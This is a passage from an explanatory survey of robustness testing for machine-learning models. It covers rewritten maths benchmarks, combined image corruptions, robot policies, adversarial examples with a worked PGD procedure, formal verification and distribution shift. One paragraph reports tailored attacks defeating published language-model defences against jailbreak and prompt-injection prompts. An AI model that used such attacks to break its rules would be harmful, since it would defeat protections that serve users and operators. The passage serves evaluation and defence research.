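| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drop in the third column as a hint that the models had seen GSM8K in training, and suggested that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. The statistics are too weak to support this reading. Phi-3-mini's scores on the 50 rewritten sets had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Its score on the original set was 4.3 points above their average, or 1.5 standard deviations, which is not unusual for one set of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues got a much stronger result by using a test that treats the original score as exact. In an appendix, they concede that their results are not statistically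 significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues, who allow for uncertainty in both scores.

Still, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions, which one model's bad luck wouldn't explain. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, and these may have been a little easier than the rewritten versions. The rewritten versions have somewhat more three-digit answers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the models could add numbers of that size almost perfectly.

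*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment. Across the 15 models it compared, scores fell by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 7.7 in the original figures. Every model still did worse on the rewritten questions, some by less than a point. The rerun also exposed a probable error in the original table, which gives 25.6% on rewritten questions for both the basic version of Gemma-7b and the version trained to follow instructions. In the rerun, the basic version scored 47.7% and the instruction-trained version 22.8%.

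So a small drop was probably real for many of the small models, but its cause is unsettled. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), for example, still treats it as a sign of memorisation. Small open models continue to lose accuracy on the rewritten questions, according to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), which reports 52.9% for the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B. Among the strongest models, the drop was already very small in 2024, when GPT-4o lost 0.1 points.

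The irrelevant statements lowered accuracy by far more than chance could explain. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Some other problems are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well read the question the same way. Before claiming that a change doesn't affect the answer, a tester would do well to have a few people answer the altered questions.

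### Several changes at once

Most of these tests make one change at a time, but darkness, rain and a dirty lens may affect a car's camera together. Three kinds of change, each at severity 0 to 5, give 6³ = 216 combinations, and four give 1,296. To test them all, the tester has to run the model on the whole test set once for each combination.

If two changes acted independently, a tester could estimate a model's accuracy under both by multiplying its accuracies under each. A model that is right on 90% of images under one change and 80% under the other should then be right on 72% under both. This estimate is rough even when the changes are independent, because it counts the model's ordinary mistakes twice. If a model has 82% accuracy and neither change affects it, multiplying predicts 67% instead of 82%.

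Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, try to predict results for the combinations without assuming independence. Their program runs every test with one or two changes. With three kinds of change, that covers 90 of the 216 combinations, plus the unaltered images. It then trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on these results to predict the other 125. They tried it on five tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in street scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions from the website Quora. They report an error below 7% in overall robustness, with 60% to 80% fewer model runs.

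The random forest's predictions were less accurate for the hardest combinations than overall. When all three changes were at severity 3 or higher, the prediction error reached 10.9 points on one of the tasks. Over 90% of the individual predictions were within 10 points, but that figure covers all 216 combinations, including those the random forest had trained on. If all the predictions that missed by more than 10 points were for the 125 new combinations, they could make up as many as one in six of those. The predictions are accurate enough for deciding which combinations to run in full, but not for approving a traffic-sign reader for combinations that nobody has run.

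The method would also miss a failure that appears only when three changes occur together. Arif and colleagues suggest running a few three-change tests where a tester suspects such a failure.

### Changes during a robot's task

Conditions can also change while a robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests this on simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It covers 17 robot policies, the networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It makes 22 kinds of change before the robot starts, such as moving an object or the camera, and 20 during the task, such as putting an obstacle in the robot's path. The researchers checked all 1,648 altered tasks six times to make sure they were still possible, and used 335 of them, based on eight of the original 40 tasks, for the evaluation.

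| Policy | No change | Change before the start | Change during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

All 17 of these recent policies scored much lower under the changes. Changes during the task lowered scores by an average of 26.5 points. The ordinary score was a poor predictor of which policy would be most robust, since FastWAM scores 4.5 points higher than π0.5 without changes but lower under both kinds of change.

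The same change can have a different effect during a task than before it starts, so testing only one case is not enough to predict the other. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the researchers moved the object's destination beforehand, but only 29.2% when they moved it during the task. When they changed the camera view, it succeeded 6.3% of the time if the change came beforehand and 60.8% if it came during the task, perhaps because the robot had already done part of the work with the original view.

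Making the robot pause after a disturbance is a possible remedy. In the tests, it raised the success rate by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies tried, but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth.

Most policies performed well with reworded instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, succeeded 94.6% of the time when the instruction was reworded before the task started. But some high-scoring policies also made nearly the same movements after the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text, and made grasping movements when the object was no longer there. A policy whose movements don't depend on the instruction will pass any rewording test. Testing whether a policy follows instructions requires the robot equivalent of a contrast set, in which a small edit to the instruction calls for a different movement.

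Combined changes had the largest effect. Cosmos Policy succeeded 87.5% of the time under one change and 99.2% under another. With both, it succeeded 12.9% of the time, whereas independent effects would have left it at nearly 90%. Four other policies collapsed in the same way. Adding a third change to a similar pair made little further difference, which fits TestifAI's assumption that testing pairs exposes most problems.

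These collapses call for caution because all five policies ended up between 9% and 13%, or about one task in eight, and the benchmark has eight test tasks. The combined changes may have made the other seven tasks nearly impossible for any policy. The paper describes a human review of tasks with single changes, so someone should check that the tasks with combined changes can still be done.

### Do the changes resemble those in use?

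A controlled change is useful to a hospital or a carmaker only if it affects the model as real conditions would. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, checked this for medical images. They trained a generative model to redraw an X-ray as if it had come from a different scanner or a patient of the other sex, while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy largely the same. They then measured how much the performance of classifiers trained on images from one scanner or one sex changed on the redrawn images, on images with simple edits such as blur or extra contrast, and on real images from the other scanner or sex.

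The table shows how well each kind of test tracked the real change in performance. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. Rank agreement is 1 if the test puts all the results in the right order and 0 if its order is no better than chance.

| Real change | Correlation: redrawn | Correlation: best simple edit | Rank agreement: redrawn | Rank agreement: best simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
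| Patient's sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

For chest X-rays, this is strong evidence that the choice of input change matters. Moving to the Philips scanner made the classifiers worse, and moving to the other scanner made them better. Tests with the redrawn images predicted the direction correctly every time, whereas tests with the simple edits underestimated the first effect and missed the second. The correlation of 0.93 is probably due largely to these two opposite effects, because the rank agreement is only 0.49. A hospital could use the redrawn images to learn whether a new scanner will make its classifier worse, but should be more careful about using them to choose between classifiers.

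On mammograms, the correlation was 0.69. Tests with the redrawn images predicted the direction of the change in performance correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated how much performance fell, especially for one older scanner. Tests with the simple edits mostly predicted almost no change.

The method also needs many images from the new scanner to train the generative model, but these images don't need diagnoses. Stammel and colleagues add that changing the patient's recorded sex may also change other features correlated with it in the data, such as how staff took the image, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sex.

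Tests that use simple edits can also underestimate robustness. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who argue that ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks do this in many applications, because they give the model no chance to learn from repeated exposure to the same damage. For example, a camera with a scratched lens produces thousands of images with the same scratch, and a system could adapt to it. A later section covers whether ImageNet-C scores predict accuracy on photographs from new sources.

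Severe or combined changes can also produce images that no camera would take. Arif and colleagues tried to screen these out with an automatic measure of realism, but found that one image could be easy to recognise and another with the same score unrecognisable. They leave the limit to people who know the application.

### Rare conditions

Testers disagree about how much attention to give realistic but rare changes. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021) that testers should look for failures in corner cases even if average performance barely depends on them. A system with 99% accuracy can have a severe fault in the remaining 1%. An ordinary test counts a missed stop sign the same whether or not a pedestrian is crossing, and mistaking a person for an animal the same as mistaking a cat for a dog. Software engineers,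 by contrast, write tests for particular conditions that could break a program, and decide what to fix first by how bad the failure would be.

The opposing argument is that test results should reflect the conditions users will meet. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness by weighting each kind of corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world, but their benchmark weights all 15 kinds equally. Frosted-glass blur therefore counts as much as a change in brightness, which outdoor cameras are exposed to every day. ResNet-50's corruption error was 89% for frosted-glass blur and 57% for brightness, so equal weighting makes the model look worse than it would be for most outdoor cameras.

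The weights can matter a lot. In an invented example, two networks read road signs in a region where it snows 1% of the time.

| Invented error rates | Clear weather | Snow | Equal weights | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2% | 40% | 21% | 2.4% |
| Network B | 4% | 10% | 7% | 4.1% |

B is the better network if all weather conditions count equally, but A is better if they are weighted by how often they occur. Even with that weighting, B is the better choice if a mistake in snow does more than 6.6 times as much harm as one in clear weather, perhaps because cars take longer to stop. Neither frequency nor a list of corner cases is therefore enough to choose a network, because the choice also depends on how much harm each failure does. Rostamzadeh and colleagues make this point about harm, which the opposing argument doesn't address.

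The two positions conflict less when testers are looking for failures. Testers can't judge the importance of a failure they haven't found, and they can often do little more than guess how frequently a rare condition occurs, so it makes sense to test corner cases first and estimate their importance afterwards. They should then publish the result for each condition as well as the average, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do. A buyer in northern Norway can use network A's 40% error rate in snow, because an average that assumes snow 1% of the time doesn't apply there.

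## Searching for the worst input, and proving there is none

In a worst-case test, a program searches for a separate change to each input that will make the network fail. The tester decides only how large the change may be. With snow, typing errors and reworded instructions, the tester instead chooses the change in advance and applies it to every input.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, although the right answer hasn't changed. For images, testers usually limit how far each brightness value may move. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the limit ε is 8/255, each red, green and blue value may rise or fall by at most 8. This is an ℓ∞ limit, which restricts the largest single change. An ℓ2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

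Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that the network gets right under every allowed change δ:

(1/*n*) Σ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[*f*(*xᵢ* + δ) = *yᵢ*]

The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an image counts as a failure if any one change makes the model answer wrongly.

Such small changes work because the search makes them all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a linear classifier takes a small colour photograph as 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1, and each of its weights is 0.05 or −0.05. Its score for the right answer is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.031 = 4.8, and the probability falls to 0.07. Random movements of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by only 0.09. A tester who added random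 noise of this size would almost never find the failure.

### Projected gradient descent on one image

A deep network is not linear, so the search has to take small steps and recalculate the harmful direction each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same kind of calculation as training, but it holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)))

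Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the common settings for CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255. For a photograph of a frog, the search goes as follows:

1. The program makes a small random change to every brightness value. One value might go from 120 to 117.
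2. It runs the network and calculates whether raising each value slightly would raise or lower the loss for "frog".
3. It moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The 117 becomes 119.
4. It returns any value outside its permitted range, here 112 to 128, to the nearest end.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often ten times or more, and succeeds if the network stops answering "frog".

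If the harmful direction stays the same, the example value climbs to 128 and stays there. Testers usually repeat the search from several random starts because one run can get stuck.

Developers can also train against this search by choosing the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*)]

For each training image, PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a change that raises the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. This method, called adversarial training, is slow because every training step includes a whole PGD search.

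Faster versions of adversarial training search with a single step, but the models they train can suddenly lose their robustness to stronger searches. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes this collapse to a change in the weights that doesn't show up in the training loss. One strong fast method collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10.

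### Defences that passed weak tests

A search that finds no harmful change doesn't prove that none exists. The accuracy it measures is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a poor search can make a network look more robust than it is.

Many early defences, often unintentionally, hid harmful changes from PGD without removing them, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value before the network reads it. A tiny change in a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so PGD has no direction to follow. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the direction as if the rounding weren't there. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

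AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, made it harder for a model to look robust just because the test was weak. It runs four searches for a change that makes the model misclassify an image, and it counts the image as correct only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth alters random squares of the image and uses only the network's outputs, so masking the gradients doesn't stop it.

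The public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry. Its CIFAR-10 list includes two defences published at conferences in 2019 and 2020 with worst-case accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%, barely above the 0% that an undefended network scores.

Developers can overfit to a fixed attack as they can to a fixed test set. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, and it ranks entries by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. Tailored attacks lowered one defence's accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. Another's fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, which moved it out of first place.

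The table shows the top leaderboard entries in 2026. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench, and the ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Test set | Limit on each value | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, this is a large improvement over the best-known adversarially trained network from 2018, which scored 44.04%. The new network still fails on more than a quarter of the photographs, even after training on 300 million extra synthetic images. The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high, because fitted attacks lowered the same defence's scores on the CIFAR tests by two to three points.

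The leaderboard is also an incomplete record of progress. Bunzel notes that its newest entry dates from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points with a larger model and far more data. That puts it at about 71%, higher than any ImageNet entry Bunzel lists.

### Formal verification

A developer who wants a guarantee has to prove that no harmful change exists. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how verification programs do this. The simplest method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "frog" is higher than the highest score possible for any other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

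The ranges quickly become too wide. In one example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them to get 2*x*₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a program that uses only the ranges of *y*₁ and *y*₂ computes a range of −4 to 4. An overly wide range never produces a false proof, but it can prevent the program from proving something true.

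Better verifiers track how each unit depends on the original inputs, which gives the correct range here. If the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem into cases. The usual unit, a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the verifier can treat the two possibilities separately. Each split may double the number of cases. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. Memory is also a limit, because standard verifiers need the network's weights and their own calculations to fit on one graphics processor.

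Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182.

| Network | Weights | Change | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
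| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Mostly sensor readings, by up to 40% | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 on every value | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet network | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 |

The last row shows that large networks can be verified, but mainly when the change to the input is very small or the network's design is simple. The type of change matters as well. One benchmark covers the movement of an indoor camera, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Verifiers can handle more natural changes if someone builds a network to imitate them, but the proof then applies only to the imitation.

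Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it much less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, one such network in the competition had 57.19% ordinary accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier proved the right answer. The verifier ran out of time on another 1.34% of images, so the network's true worst-case accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. With a limit of 2/255, a similar network had 83.54% ordinary and 66.04% certified accuracy.

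Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, because no attack can succeed on an image with a valid proof of robustness. The best RobustBench network has no such proofs, but a new attack would have to halve its 73.71% accuracy under attack before the certified network became more robust. For most uses, the uncertified network is probably the better choice.

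Verification programs also have bugs. NeuralSAT came fourth in the main track despite giving 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This may be real progress, but ACT gave ten faulty answers on other benchmarks, and the organisers can't easily catch a false proof on this one because its creators had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. Vibecheck, which two people built in two months mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, came second with no faulty answers.

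Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size because it only has to run them. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Suppose the network would give class A for at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is over one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an ℓ2 size below

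*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the majority answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Moving the image by a distance *r* moves the cloud of noisy copies by *r*. In the worst case, the cloud moves straight out of the region that the network assigns to class A. The share of copies in class A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which reaches one half when *r* equals *R*.

For example, let σ be 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the network classifies 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies as "goldfish". With 99.9% confidence, *p* is at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. This radius covers a change to a single brightness value of 58% of its range. But an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, and spreading a change of the same total size evenly over them changes each by only 0.58/√150,528 = 0.0015, or less than half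 a brightness level out of 255. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, each value would change by 2.7 levels.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and each answer takes thousands of runs. More noise can increase the radius but makes the image harder to recognise. The proof is also statistical, so even if all 10,000 copies agreed, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.9997, which corresponds to a radius of 0.86.

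Smoothing and verification can show that small changes to an image won't alter the model's answer. On a labelled test image, we can also check that this answer is correct. A new image has no label, so neither method can show that the model's answer is right.

### Language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. A proof is practical only if the permitted inputs follow a structure the verifier can use, such as a formal grammar.

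The competition's language benchmark avoids this problem by verifying a network of only 4,000 weights. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network classifies the list. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. Each proof covers a range of values around the lists for a sentence and its paraphrases. It doesn't cover the language model that produces the lists, and the list for a new paraphrase may fall outside the range.

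Testers therefore rely on attacks for large language models, and defences that first appeared strong have largely failed against later attacks, as image defences did. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against prompts that try to make a model break its rules or follow an outsider's instructions. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low success rate on a fixed list of attack prompts is weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence and try again.

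### When nobody is attacking

Cameras and weather alter images without selecting the changes most likely to cause an error. In the linear example above, random noise would have to be about 25 standard deviations from its average effect to change the answer. A network with 0% worst-case accuracy may therefore work well for years with an ordinary noisy camera. Conversely, a network that classifies correctly under every change of up to 8/255 may still fail in fog, which changes many pixel values by much more. RobustBench ranks robustness to such corruptions separately.

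Worst-case results matter more when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. Almost any combination of the collision-warning network's five measurements may occur in flight, so a counterexample could describe a real encounter. Worst-case results also matter when software uses a network to score thousands of designs and keeps the best, because the software may find designs that the network scores too highly, even when nobody intends an attack.

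People who spread AI-generated images as real have a reason to fool the tools that detect them, but ordinary tests of those tools leave out such attempts. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, searched for changes to a strip at the top or bottom of a picture that would fool a detector even after resizing and compression. A detector that was nearly perfect on clean images then mistook many fakes for real photographs. The study is small, and its tables give conflicting rates for this error, 36% and 78%, but either would be serious for a website that relied on the detector.

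### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet under ℓ∞ limits.

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some of this loss is unavoidable. A simple case similar to theirs has one strong feature that gives the right answer 95% of the time and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature averages 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse their averages, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is too large for the attacker to reverse, so a classifier that uses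 only that feature stays at 95%. This robust classifier is almost five points less accurate than the other when there is no attack, and more data wouldn't close that gap.

Photographs may not be like this. People recognise objects in them despite changes of 8/255, so an accurate and robust classifier seems possible in principle. The loss of ordinary accuracy has also shrunk with more training data. On RobustBench, an undefended CIFAR-10 network has an ordinary accuracy of 94.78%, while one of the same design, trained with ten million synthetic images, has an ordinary accuracy of 93.69% and a worst-case accuracy of 63.89%. Another entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% worst-case accuracy. Bunzel's averages include much older and weaker defences.

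Bunzel replies that buyers don't have to choose the same design. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores 99.5% on unaltered images, almost six points more than the most robust network. The robust network gets 73.71% of attacked images right. If attacks always fool the ordinary classifier, the robust one is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. A company that sorts its own product photographs would lose accuracy by choosing the robust network, which would be worthwhile only if mistakes on attacked images did much more harm than other mistakes.

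## Tests on data from other places, times and groups

Data from another hospital or a later year can differ from the training data in many ways at once, including some that nobody would think to simulate, whereas a blurred or attacked photograph differs from the original only in the way the tester chose. To measure the effect of these differences, the tester collects labelled data from the new source and compares the model's accuracy on it with its accuracy on fresh data from the original source.

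### Other hospitals and later years

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets for such tests. One, Camelyon17, has about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals and is used to test tumour detection. Networks trained on images from some of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new images from those hospitals but only 70.3% of images from a hospital not used in training, where guessing would score 50%. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and earlier work on similar slides suggests that this is the main difference between hospitals' slides.

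Part of that 23-point drop could be because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify. Koh and colleagues check for this kind of effect by training other networks on a mixture that includes data from the new source, then scoring both sets of networks on that source. They did this for FMoW, a collection of satellite images that a network sorts into 62 kinds of building and land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions. Networks trained only on the old images scored 32.3%, while those that also had some recent images scored 48.6%. Training only on old images therefore lowered the score by about 16 points, but the task was hard even for networks trained with recent images. *Wild-Time* (2022) provides seven more datasets that change over time.

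WILDS can't show how often a new place or time lowers a model's accuracy, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large drop. They left out several real shifts that barely affected accuracy, including driving scenes from different locations and Yelp reviews from later years.

A network can also learn to recognise the hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports results for networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Each network's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from them, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana set contained few pneumonia cases, so the second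 score is uncertain by about 0.07 either way.

The team found that a network could tell which of the two training sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the source helped predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed it, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861 without examining the lungs. To see whether networks exploited this difference, the team varied it. When pneumonia was equally common in both sources, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one source, the network's score rose on its own test set but not in Indiana. The network gained this shortcut from the addition of a second hospital's data, which is a natural remedy for poor results elsewhere.

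### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found good reason to keep some trust in ordinary test scores despite results like these. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on data like its training set. They rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the function used in randomised smoothing. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

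| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs gathered in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The replication by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| FMoW, before 2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (pre-trained networks) | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs with random noise | 0.44 |

More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model only along the line. Accuracy still fell on the shifted data, but at least in the first three rows, a developer who picked the model with the best ordinary score would have had one of the best models for the shifted data too.

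Miller and colleagues offer a simple case in which such a line must appear. Each input is a long list of numbers, *x* = *y*μ + noise, where the label *y* is 1 or −1, μ is the signal and the noise has standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). In the new setting, the signal shrinks by a factor α, the noise grows by a factor γ, and the signal also moves in a random direction. With thousands of inputs, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so it hardly affects the classifier. That leaves

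Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5% and an accuracy of 80% falls to 72.2%. This result assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. A move to a clinic without surgical ink would violate this assumption, because it removes the feature that the networks use.

Camelyon17 is the most worrying exception. Networks that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate at the new one, so an ordinary test score is almost no help in choosing between them. Averaging each design's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

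### Effective robustness

Where there is a line, a model can improve on shifted data merely by being more accurate in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the accuracy that the line predicts:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β gives the accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy usually reach on the shifted test. Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If standard models with those ordinary scores usually get 68% and 79% on the shifted test, A's effective robustness is 7 points and B's is −3. B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, so a buyer might reasonably prefer it. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change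 in shifted accuracy when a technique is applied to a network.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models. The natural shifts included a replication of ImageNet, neighbouring video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. A critic found problems with some of ObjectNet's labels, but accuracy still fell substantially after allowing for them.

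Most techniques that protected networks against artificial noise, blur or attacks gave no effective robustness to the natural shifts. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore a weak guide to accuracy on photographs from a new source. Whether protection carries over may depend on how closely the artificial change matches the real one. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training on artificial blur did help with real blurry photographs.

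Adversarially trained networks had some effective robustness to small changes between video frames, averaging 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so they were less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary networks.

Only larger and more varied training data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Size alone isn't enough, since another network trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

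### Patients for whom better models do worse

When models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better on average on a shifted test set, that average can hide groups of examples on which they do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches a shifted test set for such groups. It selects a fixed number of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do as badly as possible compared with the other models. The team selected the examples using some models and checked the selection on others.

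In their main example, networks trained on four public collections of chest X-rays classified X-rays from a fifth as normal or abnormal. Across the networks, accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy on all 71,433 X-rays from the fifth collection, but −0.46 with accuracy on a selected 55,000 of them.

The 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, are the largest subset the team found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower across models. The percentage is neither an error rate nor the share of patients whom the best model fails. MIT's computer science department reported in its news article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second, but the study didn't measure that.

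In an invented example, two models classify X-rays from 1,000 patients. Both models are right on 680, only the better model is right on 120, only the worse one is right on 70, and both are wrong on 130. If we leave out the 120, the better model is right on 77% of the remaining 880 and the worse one on 85%. The better model is therefore less accurate on a subset with 88% of the patients, even though it was wrong and the other model right on only 7% of all 1,000.

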